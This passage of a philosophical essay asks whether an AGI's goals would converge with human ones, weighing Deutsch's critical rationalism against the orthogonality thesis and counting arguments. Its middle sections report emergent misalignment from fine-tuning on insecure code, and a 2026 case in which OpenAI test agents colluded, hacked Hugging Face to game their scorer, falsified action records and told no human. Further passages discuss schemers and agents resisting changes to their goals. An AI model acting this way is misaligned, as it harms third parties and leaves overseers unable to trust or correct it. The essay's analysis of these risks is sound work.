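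The strong form could also turn out to be false in a way that makes things worse. Yudkowsky reports that Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, takes seriously the possibility that powerful AIs can keep only some kinds of goals as they reflect on themselves. They might be unable to keep human-friendly goals.

Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they had in mind, even if they knew how to build the intelligence. He expects an AI that counts grains of sand to be easier to make than one with humanlike values.

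Claims about likelihood need another kind of evidence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that many people wrongly conclude from "an unfriendly AI is possible" that "an unfriendly AI is likely", and sometimes that "an unfriendly AI is almost certain". The thesis's name may be part of the reason, since people often take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". In one poll, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. But in a reworded poll, 10 of 13 people chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These polls are far too small to show how common the mistake is, but some people probably make it.

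The same post lists reasons why intelligence and friendly goals might go together in practice. The simplest is that nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with humans. If such an AI turned out to be about as easy to build as any other, most AIs would be compatible with humans, even though paperclip maximisers would still be possible.

The reconstructed argument therefore supports only the claim about possibility. One comprehensible paperclip maximiser would make that claim true, and the universality thesis does not rule it out. The other claims depend on how people build AIs. If engineers could understand a half-trained machine in practice, they might notice a bad goal and correct it, which would make bad goals less likely but not impossible.

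### Does the number of possible minds make bad goals likely?

Yudkowsky's enormous number is about what is possible, but readers could easily take it to show what is likely. If nearly all possible goals would be bad for us, an AI's goal may seem almost certain to be bad for us too. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post on LessWrong, describes the general pattern. When we draw from a space that contains many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

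We often have reason to expect an outcome that is rare among the possibilities. Nearly all the books in a bookshop make sense, even though nearly all the possible ways to fill 300 pages with letters are gibberish, because writers don't choose their letters at random. To infer what will probably happen from the number of possibilities, you also need to know how one gets picked.

Belrose and Pope (2024) objected to one argument of this kind in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. It appears in a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, about "schemers", AIs that pretend to share our aims while secretly planning to gain power. The argument is that schemers could have many different secret goals, whereas an AI that isn't scheming must have benign motives. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers, which seems to be a reason to expect a schemer.

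Belrose and Pope answered that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. A network that gets all its training examples right could respond to new examples in countless ways, and nearly all of those ways are wrong. Yet trained networks often do well on new examples. Training evidently favours some possibilities over others, so we can't predict its results by counting the possibilities.

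Some people on both sides of the dispute agree that a strict counting argument, which gives every possible goal the same chance, is very weak. In a looser version, many different goals might lead an AI to behave well in training, and if we don't know which of them training favours, we shouldn't be confident of getting the one we want. Some defenders added that networks do well on new examples partly because researchers worked hard to find methods for this, and that nobody yet knows the equivalent methods for preventing scheming. That seems a reasonable answer to anyone who expects good goals to appear by themselves. But this reasoning rests on our ignorance about training, and it would be just as strong if there were only a few thousand possible minds.

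Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* extends the objection to Yudkowsky's whole map, which it compares to the creationist argument that evolution could never have found a working protein among so many useless ones. Evolution changes things that already work rather than searching at random. Our proteins for seeing red and green are about 96 per cent similar, so evolution can get from one to the other fairly easily. Engineers also start from what already exists, in their case earlier AI systems and a great deal of human-produced data, so most of the minds on Yudkowsky's map have a negligible chance of ever existing.

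Gyges accepts that a very intelligent system could want almost anything, but thinks that Yudkowsky's confidence in disaster has always rested on a counting argument. Some evidence supports this. In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. The size of mind design space could not justify that claim.

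But Yudkowsky does not rely on the size of mind design space alone. In a discussion of his orthogonality article, he said that this size doesn't finish the argument and "might arguably prove too much if applied sloppily". He listed it because it counteracts other sloppy intuitions. In their book, he and Soares also argue from an analogy with evolution. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* describes this analogy and objects that the book's arguments aren't rooted in evidence. A bad analogy would be a different flaw from a bad argument about the number of possible minds.

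Gyges still thinks that careless people could cause a disaster with AI, and that starting from human data wouldn't necessarily prevent it. A machine that learned its values from us might learn ones that are bad for us. His example is negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters above all else.

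## Would an AI that learned from human culture start with human goals?

The missing premise might be that an AGI would get its first values from us. Deutsch told Harris that an AI's morality "would begin as our morality", because the AI would start out as a member of our society. If he is right, people could understand an AGI and it would also want roughly what they want, at least at first. Whether it would keep wanting those things depends on how minds revise their goals.

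Unlike the universality thesis, this premise is about goals. We can also test part of it now, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

### Children of our culture

Deutsch thinks that any creative mind must have a morality, since it has to decide what it wants and what to do. He told Harris that this would be true even of an unconscious AI. Harris asked whether he was assuming that designers would make the AI emulate us, when they might use "some other scheme". Deutsch answered that "we can't do otherwise" because "we have no culture other than ours". We can only teach an AGI physics, English or how to argue by drawing on human physics, human languages and human traditions, and Deutsch thinks it would learn morality along with them. He added that the first AIs would very likely be children of Western culture, which he considers the only one with an established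 tradition of criticism.

Harris replied that people could build a paperclip maximiser and "leave morality totally out of it". Deutsch then conceded that nothing fundamental rules out such a project. The concession seems to conflict with "we can't do otherwise". Perhaps he meant that engineers can't give an AGI an alien culture, but can give it a very bad piece of ours. If so, we can infer from the premise where an AGI's first values would come from, but not what they would be.

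The comparison with teenagers has a similar problem. Deutsch told Harris that adults have always tried to stop teenagers from having different ideas, and that researchers who want to shackle AIs are repeating the mistake. If they succeed, he expects a slave revolt, "and quite rightly so". But slaves who revolt may have the same values as their owners, including a love of freedom. Two people who both want to be mayor are opponents because they share that ambition. An AGI could likewise adopt our morality unchanged and still have a reason to fight us. Deutsch would avoid this by treating AGIs as people, which might work, but then our safety would depend on how we treated them as well as on what they had learned.

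Human upbringing also fails fairly often. In his interview with Naval, Deutsch said that some people become criminals "despite the entire weight of society" being directed towards preventing it. He explained that a teacher cannot put an idea into someone's head, because learning is always a creative act by the learner. This weakens the argument from culture, because if an AGI has to recreate our morality for itself, it might create something else from the same lessons, as some teenagers do.

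Deutsch also told Naval that children are universal minds, each "trying to integrate itself into our culture". He mentioned AGIs alongside children, but it is unclear whether he thought AGIs would try to integrate too. A child who wants to belong has a reason to adopt the values of the people around it, but an AGI that didn't want to belong might study those values only to learn how people behave.

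### Knowing a morality and having one

An anthropologist might live in a village for ten years and learn its moral code so well that the villagers ask her to settle their quarrels, but she might not believe any of it. Similarly, a con man has to know a great deal about what honest people expect.

The agent that chose between two plans for a paperclip factory was in this position. If engineers let it read every book, it would make better predictions about people, including what they would consider cruel, but it would still give no weight to the town's water.

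A defender of Deutsch could reply that children, unlike anthropologists, pick up values along with facts. Most children do, but they already have some desires at birth. Deutsch told Harris that we are born with likes and aversions, and that our moral ideas "begin as inborn theories", though we soon start to improve them. A child who wants comfort and approval will care what its parents think. An AGI would not inherit these desires from human ancestors, so it would start with whatever desires its engineers or its training gave it. Those might or might not make it willing to adopt our morality.

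Language models differ from both anthropologists and children. A language model first learns to predict human-written text, and developers then train it further to be a helpful assistant. It has no separate utility function that stays fixed while it learns about the world. When it imitates decent people well enough, it gives decent answers, so in its case it is hard to separate knowing our values from having them. This should make language models a favourable case for the argument from culture.

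### A model that learned to write insecure code

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) tested how stable such a model's good behaviour is. They first reported their finding in February 2025 and later extended it for *Nature*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short round of extra training, called fine-tuning, on 6,000 requests for programming help. In every example, the assistant answered with code that contained a security hole and did not mention the hole.

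As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. The researchers then asked it eight questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used another copy of GPT-4o to score the answers for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave misaligned answers about 50 per cent of the time after fine-tuning. Some answers said AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. When a user complained about their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman.

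Betley and colleagues call this "emergent misalignment". To find the cause, they trained some models on secure code and others on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Neither kind of training had a similar effect, so the insecure code alone can't explain the change. The researchers suggest that the assistant's apparent intent makes the difference. Someone who secretly puts a security hole in a stranger's program probably means harm, which isn't true of a teacher who writes the same code for a class.

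They also trained a model on numbers. They instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers, which produced 14,927 sequences in which numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, often appeared. Then they fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions formatted like the training examples. A model trained on numbers from an ordinary GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. Nothing in arithmetic makes 666 evil, so the model probably relied on associations it had learned from people.

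These results support Deutsch in one respect, because the models' bad values are recognisably ours. Nazism and contract killing are human inventions, and people were writing stories about machines enslaving humanity long before anyone built a language model. But the trouble with saying that an AI's morality would begin as "our morality" is that human writing contains many moralities, including some that most of us find horrifying, and a model that learns from all of it can learn to imitate any of them.

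Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning brings out something the model had already learned. Betley and colleagues describe work by other researchers who found a pattern inside a model and called it a "toxic persona". Training on insecure code strengthened this pattern, which then became active when users asked about unrelated things. Betley and colleagues also found misalignment after fine-tuning a model that had never been through assistant training, so assistant training can't be the whole cause.

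In a later study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal activity as they read the test questions before the narrow fine-tuning. This activity predicted, to some extent, how well aligned the models' answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the outcome depends partly on what a model was like beforehand, and not just on the bad examples.

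None of this shows that the models had a goal in the sense that a paperclip maximiser has one. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and they warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers when it had to write them in a format used for code, and Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment varies a good deal between questions. A person who sincerely wanted machines to enslave humanity would want it just as much whatever format they answered in. These models may have no settled final goals, good or bad.

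The damage was fairly easy to limit. According to Betley and colleagues, other researchers mixed insecure code with harmless examples and found that broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75 per cent of the code was insecure. A little further training on harmless examples reduced it considerably, even when the examples were on a different subject. So the original GPT-4o's good behaviour was no accident, and developers can often restore it, but it came from their choice of training as well as from human culture. A different choice made the model much worse. Broad misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models, so we can't assume that better learners will be harder to corrupt.

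### Why hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face

The fine-tuned models mostly just said bad things. An incident in which AI systems worked towards something for days gives better evidence about goals. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each agent had to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting one particular weakness in a program, but many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

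METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the agents' reasons. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other.

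The agents mainly wanted to pass the test. Those with impossible tasks couldn't pass honestly, so they tried to trick the automated scorer and hoped to find information about it at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack when it was busiest. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
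|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, so the exact numbers may be wrong. But overall, the AIs seem to have acted like exam candidates who are given an impossible question and try to break into the examiner's office.

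The agents didn't need to break in, because within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They held the flags back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got perfect scores by handing in the flags. The agents' behaviour is quite easy to follow once you know about this false belief.

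The agents also cared, or wrote as if they cared, about things that matter to people. Many shared their discoveries with no benefit to themselves, and some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chances of passing. One agent promised to take part in such an experiment and then tried to put it off. It wrote that its gut feeling was against taking part, but "continuity and fairness says go". Another proposed a risky experiment that several agents tried, but when its turn came, it calculated that the risk was too high and backed out.

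The agents generally knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One agent called the attack malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to a dataset, because it would manipulate a person, although the agents were already hacking in other ways. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

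Deutsch's comparison with teenagers fits these agents surprisingly well, but it isn't very reassuring. The agents had learned our rules well enough to notice when they were breaking them, and they broke them anyway. This doesn't prove that they knew our morality only as a set of facts, as the anthropologist knows the villagers'. People also break rules they sincerely believe in when their friends are doing it and they badly want to pass a test. But the agents hacked Hugging Face, whether they lacked our values or had them and overrode them.

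None of the agents told a human what was happening, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. One agent found exposed login details and thought about reporting them, but decided that this wasn't its task. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, which only agents read.

The investigation did not cover how training produced this behaviour. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were probably all copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from each other so readily.

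Developers now commonly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A model can learn from this to pursue a high score at other people's expense, even if nothing it has read recommends that. We don't know whether that happened here. But the use of reinforcement learning is a partial answer to Deutsch's claim that designers have only our culture to start from. They start with human writing and then add training by trial and error, which need not teach the same values.

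### Can we trust what an AI writes about its reasons?

All these conclusions about motives depend on what the agents wrote. A model's written reasoning may leave out what drives its behaviour, or give a reason that played no part. People's explanations of their own behaviour are sometimes wrong in the same ways.

There is some reason to trust the agents' reasoning here. The agents worked hard to falsify the records of their actions because they thought the scorer would read them, but Wijk and colleagues noticed that they showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. One agent speculated that its thoughts weren't logged. OpenAI also tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which gives them less practice at making it look good. And the agents wrote openly about cheating, which you wouldn't expect if their reasoning were designed to make them look innocent.

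The transcripts show what the agents were trying to do that week much more clearly than what their final goals were. An agent that wrote about helping its peers might have valued helping for its own sake, because it expected help in return, or because its training had rewarded teamwork. One agent that agreed to sacrifice its run reasoned that its own chances were probably near zero anyway, so it may have given up very little.

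The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, even though copies of that model had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change a harmless-looking description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but could not rule it out.

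In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports one of the more comforting findings, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Greenblatt gives a malicious change with a misleading description as typical of the worst cases. The finding may well be right, but it came from searches by a model that tended to adopt the agents' perspective, so the real number of cases could be higher.

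### Does any of this apply to a universal explainer?

Deutsch and his followers deny that language models are universal explainers. In their view, a language model that praises Nazis or cheats on a test is no evidence of what a real AGI would do, because it can't create explanations or criticise its own ideas. They may be right, and no experiment on a language model can prove them wrong. But by the same reasoning, they can't count the usual good behaviour of language models as evidence that an AGI would be good.

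But the argument from culture assumes that a learner with only human culture to learn from will start with our morality, and this assumption isn't limited to universal explainers. Language models are the first artificial learners to take in so much of our culture. They usually behave decently, but researchers got one to sometimes express admiration for the Nazis by training it on 6,000 examples of bad code. To claim that an AGI would be more reliable, Deutsch needs a reason based on its being a universal explainer. His view of learning seems to suggest the opposite, because a mind that has to recreate every idea for itself has more freedom than a language model to interpret what it is taught in unexpected ways.

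It would also have more freedom to change its mind. A universal explainer that had picked up Nazi ideas could examine them, find what was wrong with them and give them up, as some people raised by Nazis did. Its goals might then end up close to ours even if they had started out terrible.

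## Would a mind that can criticise any idea reason its way to human goals?

Critical rationalists expect an AGI to outgrow terrible goals, because they think bad ideas tend not to survive criticism. If they are right, an AGI's first goals matter much less than the thinking it does afterwards.

### Goals as ideas

In *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, Eli Tyre summarised this argument before replying to it, and as far as he could tell, the critical rationalists he was debating accepted his summary. It runs roughly like this:

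1. An AGI can create explanations and criticise ideas.
2. Its goals are ideas in its mind, like any others.
3. So it can criticise its goals and change them.
4. Criticism tends to improve ideas, so its goals will tend to improve.

On this view, engineers who wanted to fix an AGI's values permanently would have to stop it from criticising those values. That would either ruin its creativity or leave it enslaved to whatever its makers believed at the time. Critical rationalists would rather bring an AGI up lovingly and argue with it. They admit that it might get stuck on a bad idea for a while, as neurotic people do, and that a powerful AGI could do a lot of damage before it got unstuck. The editor who introduced Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) says that Deutsch wants AGI to be "free to conjecture" and that several other contributors to the book would consider this dangerous.

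Speaking to Harris, Deutsch rejected the idea that each moral judgement rests on a deeper one, down to a foundation that nothing can change. He pointed out that some adults come to want things that contradict their inborn desires. Some choose celibacy. His favourite example is parachuting, in which people turn an inborn fear of heights into a source of fun. Harris added that men would spend all their time donating to sperm banks if genes dictated what they want.

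These are good examples of people overcoming inborn desires. But parachutists still want to live, which is why they pack their parachutes so carefully. They overcome their fear because they enjoy excitement and know that the parachute will probably open. So perhaps people can revise any of their desires, but each revision depends on other desires they still have.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

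Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) also think that a general intelligence could reconsider its goals, but they don't rely on Deutsch's theory of knowledge. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, they argue that people who warn about AI use "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control is about general intelligence, which is like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal an agent already has. Müller and Cannon think each claim is true in its own sense. But if "intelligence" changes meaning between the two claims, we can't combine them to conclude that AI threatens our existence.

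They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general also has to decide which battles are worth fighting, and may choose to lose one. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child can remember that the point is for both of them to have fun, and let the child win.

AI-risk theorists often describe a chess computer that wants only to win. It realises that it needs electricity and computing power and that it can't win if someone switches it off, so it may decide to kill everyone. Müller and Cannon point out that to reach that decision, the computer must already be thinking about more than the chessboard. They ask why it would consider bribery, power stations and human extinction but never consider whether some things are more important than winning.

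The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months, in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He agrees that a superintelligence could think about all of this, but considering a claim is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent can consider the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, but it is less likely to believe it. If "better" means "leads to more wins", a game-playing machine would correctly conclude that keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

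Müller and Cannon could fairly reply that "better" doesn't mean that. Whether it has a meaning independent of anyone's goals is a question about moral truth, but we can see a gap in their argument without settling it. They say that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, and conclude that anyone who thinks a general intelligence wouldn't do so needs "very substantial new arguments". The human example shows that a general intelligence can revise its goals, but not that every one would, or which goals it would choose. Their overall claim is also modest, since they think purely instrumental AI could still do very serious damage.

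### What an agent judges its goals by

Tyre also expects an AGI's goals to change. He thinks they would change more easily than ours because an AGI could edit its own code, while we can't yet rewire our neurons. He disagrees with the critical rationalists about how the criticism would work.

He starts with a student who plans to become a doctor and is having second thoughts. The student might wonder whether he would be happier as a philosopher or a hermit. He might hear that he could save more lives by working in finance and giving a tenth of his salary to fight malaria. He might look up what doctors earn, or realise that he chose medicine because he thought his parents wouldn't love him otherwise. Each of these criticisms of his goal appeals to something else he cares about, such as happiness, saving lives, money or independence.

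Now suppose someone tells the student to give up medicine and spend his life painting things orange, because then there would be many more orange things in the world. This is true, and there is nothing wrong with the reasoning. But the student doesn't care how many orange things there are, so the argument gives him no reason to change his plans.

The student can also criticise the values he used as standards. If he asks why he wants money, he may answer that he wants security or exciting holidays, and he can question those too. Tyre thinks this questioning can end only in things the student wants for their own sake or in a circle of reasons. He means that there is a reason why someone cares about a thing, not that anyone could prove they ought to care, so his argument is compatible with Popper's view that ideas don't need justification.

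A set of goals can therefore be open to criticism and still be stable. Tyre imagines a safe pill that permanently changes your sex drive. He thinks most asexual people would refuse a pill that increased it, because they would gain a troublesome new need, while people with a high sex drive would be horrified at losing theirs. Both groups could think freely about the change and still reject it. Tyre says he has seen this pattern many times in workshops he runs. But on his worksheets he asked whether people would rather make everyone in the world asexual or everyone bisexual, so the answers are weak evidence about what people would choose for themselves.

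A paperclip maximiser could be stable in the same way. It could think of other goals, and each time it would ask whether adopting the new goal would lead to more paperclips. This answers the objection that an AGI could keep a fixed goal only if someone crippled its creativity, because the maximiser doesn't have to avoid any thoughts.

One of Tyre's opponents suggested that AGIs that wanted only to understand the universe would still need us, because they would have to learn how to cooperate with each other and could learn this from human politics. Tyre answered that they would keep our civilisation going only if that were the best use of the planet by their own standards, not just a useful one. They might learn much more by reading our books and then running experiments on us.

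Tyre asks his opponents for an example of someone who judged a goal by a value they didn't hold. It is hard to think of one. People raised as Nazis who later rejected Nazism had usually kept some compassion or respect for the truth that conflicted with the ideology. But a follower of Popper could object that no example would refute Tyre, because he can always suppose that the value was already there. People also acquire new goals without argument, for example by falling in love or having a child. Tyre's account doesn't explain those changes very well, but they don't support the critical rationalist either, because criticism didn't produce them.

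### Could an argument move every mind?

Yudkowsky bases his claim that every argument would fail to persuade some possible mind partly on the number of possible minds. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, he also argues from the fact that minds are physical. Suppose that when a mind agrees with an argument, one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. Someone could build a nearly identical mind that disagrees because the transistor puts out −3 volts instead. Yudkowsky imagines a little grey man who climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor at the crucial moment and changes its output. If an argument persuaded every possible mind, something would have to stop him, but the machine contains nothing that would.

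Yudkowsky thinks people find this hard to accept because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a reasonable core that reads the AI's code and overrules the bad parts. But the AI is only its code. If you removed every assumption from a mind, you would be left with something like a rock, which is impartial but reaches no conclusions. He also describes people, including himself in 1996, who hoped that an AI left perfectly free would find its own way to virtue.

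A critical rationalist needn't worry much about the little grey man, who could also make a mind reject the claim that two and two make four. Nobody expects to persuade a broken mind. The important question is whether a mind could be very good at science and still be unmoved by the case for human goals.

In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two minds watch someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One thinks the next ball will be red with probability 5/7. The other, which began with different assumptions about the barrel, says 2/7. If most of the balls really are red, the second mind will keep losing its bets. A mind that reasoned like that about everything would never build a paperclip factory, so minds that are good at getting what they want will tend to accept the same good arguments about facts. But a paperclip maximiser can ignore the case for human life without losing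 any bets or making fewer paperclips.

### Why agents tend to protect their final goals

An agent may also have a reason to stop anyone from changing its final goal. Häggström, who credits this argument to Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, imagines a paperclip maximiser that has begun to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It hasn't changed its goal yet, so it judges both goals by how many paperclips it would make. It would almost certainly make fewer if it devoted itself to ecosystems, so it keeps its goal. This is why Bostrom's maximiser resists attempts to give it a better one.

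There are exceptions, because changing a goal can sometimes be the best way to serve it. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the maximiser and tells it to change its goal. If the maximiser refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it agrees, the captor will make and look after a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal. It then sincerely wants to save ecosystems, but it never learned that they matter more than paperclips.

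The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its obsession with paperclips. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal was never really to maximise paperclips, and must have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This reply is consistent, but it makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser never abandons its goal. A critical rationalist can accept that definition and say that no creative mind would be a paperclip maximiser. The argument about criteria shows how an agent with a clear final goal would behave, but not whether an AGI would have one.

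Häggström suggests that people change their goals so readily because they don't know what they want, not because they are especially intelligent. His example of a human who resembles the maximiser is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for his next dose. An AGI with goals as muddled as ours might change them quite often. That would give people more chances to influence it, but it could also lose good goals it started with.

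### A model with four values

A small model shows how agents can criticise all their values and still end up wanting different things. Suppose there are only four possible values: care for people, fairness, clips (making as many paperclips as possible) and tidy production (keeping factories orderly). Care and fairness support each other, as do clips and tidy production, so each value in these pairs gives the other +1. Every other pair conflicts, so each value in the pair gives the other −1.

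An agent criticises a value by adding up the support it gets from the other values the agent holds. If the total is negative, the agent drops the value. It adopts a new value only if the total would be positive. It makes one change at a time, and no value is exempt from criticism.

| Starting values | Support for care | Support for fairness | Support for clips | Support for tidy production | Value dropped |
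|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care, fairness, tidy production | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 − 1 = 0 | Not held | −1 − 1 = −2 | Tidy production |
| Clips, tidy production, fairness | Not held | −1 − 1 = −2 | +1 − 1 = 0 | +1 − 1 = 0 | Fairness |

The first agent keeps care and fairness, which now score +1 each. It doesn't adopt clips or tidy production, because each would score −2. The second agent keeps clips and tidy production, at +1 each, and rejects care and fairness, at −2 each. Both agents followed the same rule, and each gave up one of its starting values. Before their criticism they shared two values, fairness and tidy production, and now they share none.

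Deutsch told Harris that if AIs began with our values and then diverged from us, the reason "can only be hardware". In the model, two agents with the same hardware and starting values can diverge if they happen to think of different criticisms first. If an agent starts with all four values (clips, tidy production, care and fairness), each value is supported by one of the others and opposed by two, for a total of −1, so the agent could drop any of them. If it drops clips first, tidy production falls to −2 and the agent drops it next, which leaves care and fairness. If it drops care first, it drops fairness next, which leaves clips and tidy production.

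A critical rationalist might object to the rule about adopting values, because Popper thought that an idea needs no support and only has to survive criticism. A rule that fits this view would let the agent adopt any value it thinks of unless the total would be negative. Both agents in the table would still end up with the same values, but an agent that starts with no values would not. Under the old rule, it would never adopt any, like Yudkowsky's rock, because they would all score zero. Under the new rule, it adopts the first value it thinks of. If that is care or fairness, it ends up with both, and otherwise it ends up valuing paperclips and tidiness.

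The numbers are invented, and different numbers would give different results. For example, if every pair of values supported each other, an agent that started with any one of them would end up with all four. So we can't use the model to predict whether real minds would converge, but it does show that being able to criticise everything doesn't guarantee convergence. To expect convergence, you also need a reason to think that minds would end up with the same values whatever they started with.

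### Problems that don't depend on what the agent wants

The best reply open to critical rationalists is that the model leaves out any test against the world. Its agents test their values only against each other, but a scientific theory can also fail by clashing with an observation, whatever the scientist hoped to see. If moral ideas face objective problems too, an agent's criticism needn't be limited to its present goals.

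Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, a post by a blogger who admires Deutsch, supports this answer with one of Deutsch's examples. If a slave had written a bestselling book, that wouldn't have logically disproved the claim that Providence intended black people to be slaves, because facts can't refute a bare moral axiom. But it would have ruined many people's explanations of slavery, and they might then have begun to question their other ideas about black people and about what makes a society good.

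This is a plausible account of how some people change their moral views. Defenders of slavery gave reasons for it, and many of those reasons were false. But a paperclip maximiser needn't have any reasons for wanting paperclips. It doesn't want them because it believes they make people happy, so discovering that they don't wouldn't change its goal.

The critical rationalist could answer that a goal without an explanation is arbitrary, and that any good critic would reject it for that reason. But many people care about the suffering of others for its own sake, and if you keep asking them why, they too run out of explanations. A mind that dropped every unexplained goal might drop kindness along with the goal of making paperclips. The critical rationalist would need to explain why kindness is better without relying on anything else humans value.

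A successful objection to a bad goal might not lead an agent to adopt a good one. Suppose some objective problem counts 2 against clips in the model, whatever else the agent wants. An agent whose goals are clips and tidy production now gives clips a total of +1 − 2 = −1 and drops that goal. Tidy production then has a total of zero, so the agent keeps it. Care and fairness would each score −1, so the agent still rejects both and cares about people no more than it did before.

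So critical rationalists would need to show that some problems count against a final goal, not just against an agent's plans or its beliefs about the world. They would also need to show that a mind couldn't ignore these problems and still be good at science, since otherwise the most dangerous minds might ignore them. Finally, they would need to show that solving them leads to goals like ours. Deutsch's argument that science and morality both grow by correcting errors makes some of this more plausible, but it doesn't establish any of it.

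### Goals can change without converging

The same blogger had earlier made the strongest version of the claim in an essay on the blog Deep Dish. He wrote that a universal explainer "will converge upon good moral explanations", so an AI more advanced than us would be morally superior to us. He already had doubts, because readers had pointed out that humans have worked on morality for thousands of years and are still capable of great evil. He estimated that people had bred and killed about two trillion animals since factory farming began.

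Lance Bush, a psychology lecturer at Cornell, asked why keeping the "best" explanations should bring everyone to the same values, when nobody expects criticism to give everyone the same favourite colour. The blogger declined to argue with him about whether morality is objective. After hundreds of responses, he retreated in the later post, saying that his narrower point had been that we could always understand an AGI's goals in principle. He quoted another reader's observation that a paperclip maximiser could explain its goals too, and acknowledged that serial killers and ruthless dictators are universal explainers. He still hoped that reason could persuade an AGI, but he was slightly more worried than before.

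Deutsch wrote in *Creative blocks* that an exceptionally creative person could do enormous harm by turning to evil. His account of history also suggests that universal explainers don't reliably improve. He told Harris that several societies had tried to establish a tradition of criticism, and that only the European Enlightenment succeeded. If he is right, moral progress depends on rare institutions as well as on minds capable of it, and an AGI might not have or want such institutions.

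The best evidence for convergence is probably that people from very different cultures have come to agree on some moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong. But these people had a lot in common from birth. Tyre lists empathy, loneliness, a dislike of pain, a sense of fairness and a desire to be liked among the feelings that most humans are born with. He thinks our values come from both these feelings and our culture, and that the feelings limit where criticism can take us but don't determine exactly where we end up. He expects that if people bred another species for intelligence until it could understand anything, it would still have quite different urges from ours.

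Tyre borrows an extreme example from a story by Yudkowsky about aliens who eat their own children. Their ancestors had far too many young, and parents who tried to spare theirs were cheating the rest of the tribe. The aliens evolved honour and friendship, much as we did, but their versions of these feelings became tied to eating children, and their word for "good" means "to eat children". They could debate ethics for centuries and become more honourable by their own standards without ever giving up the practice. The story is fiction, so it isn't evidence that such minds exist, but a critical rationalist still has to explain what argument would persuade the aliens to stop, and why it would also work on a mind that had never felt honour or friendship.

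## If there are moral truths, would every good reasoner find them and act on them?

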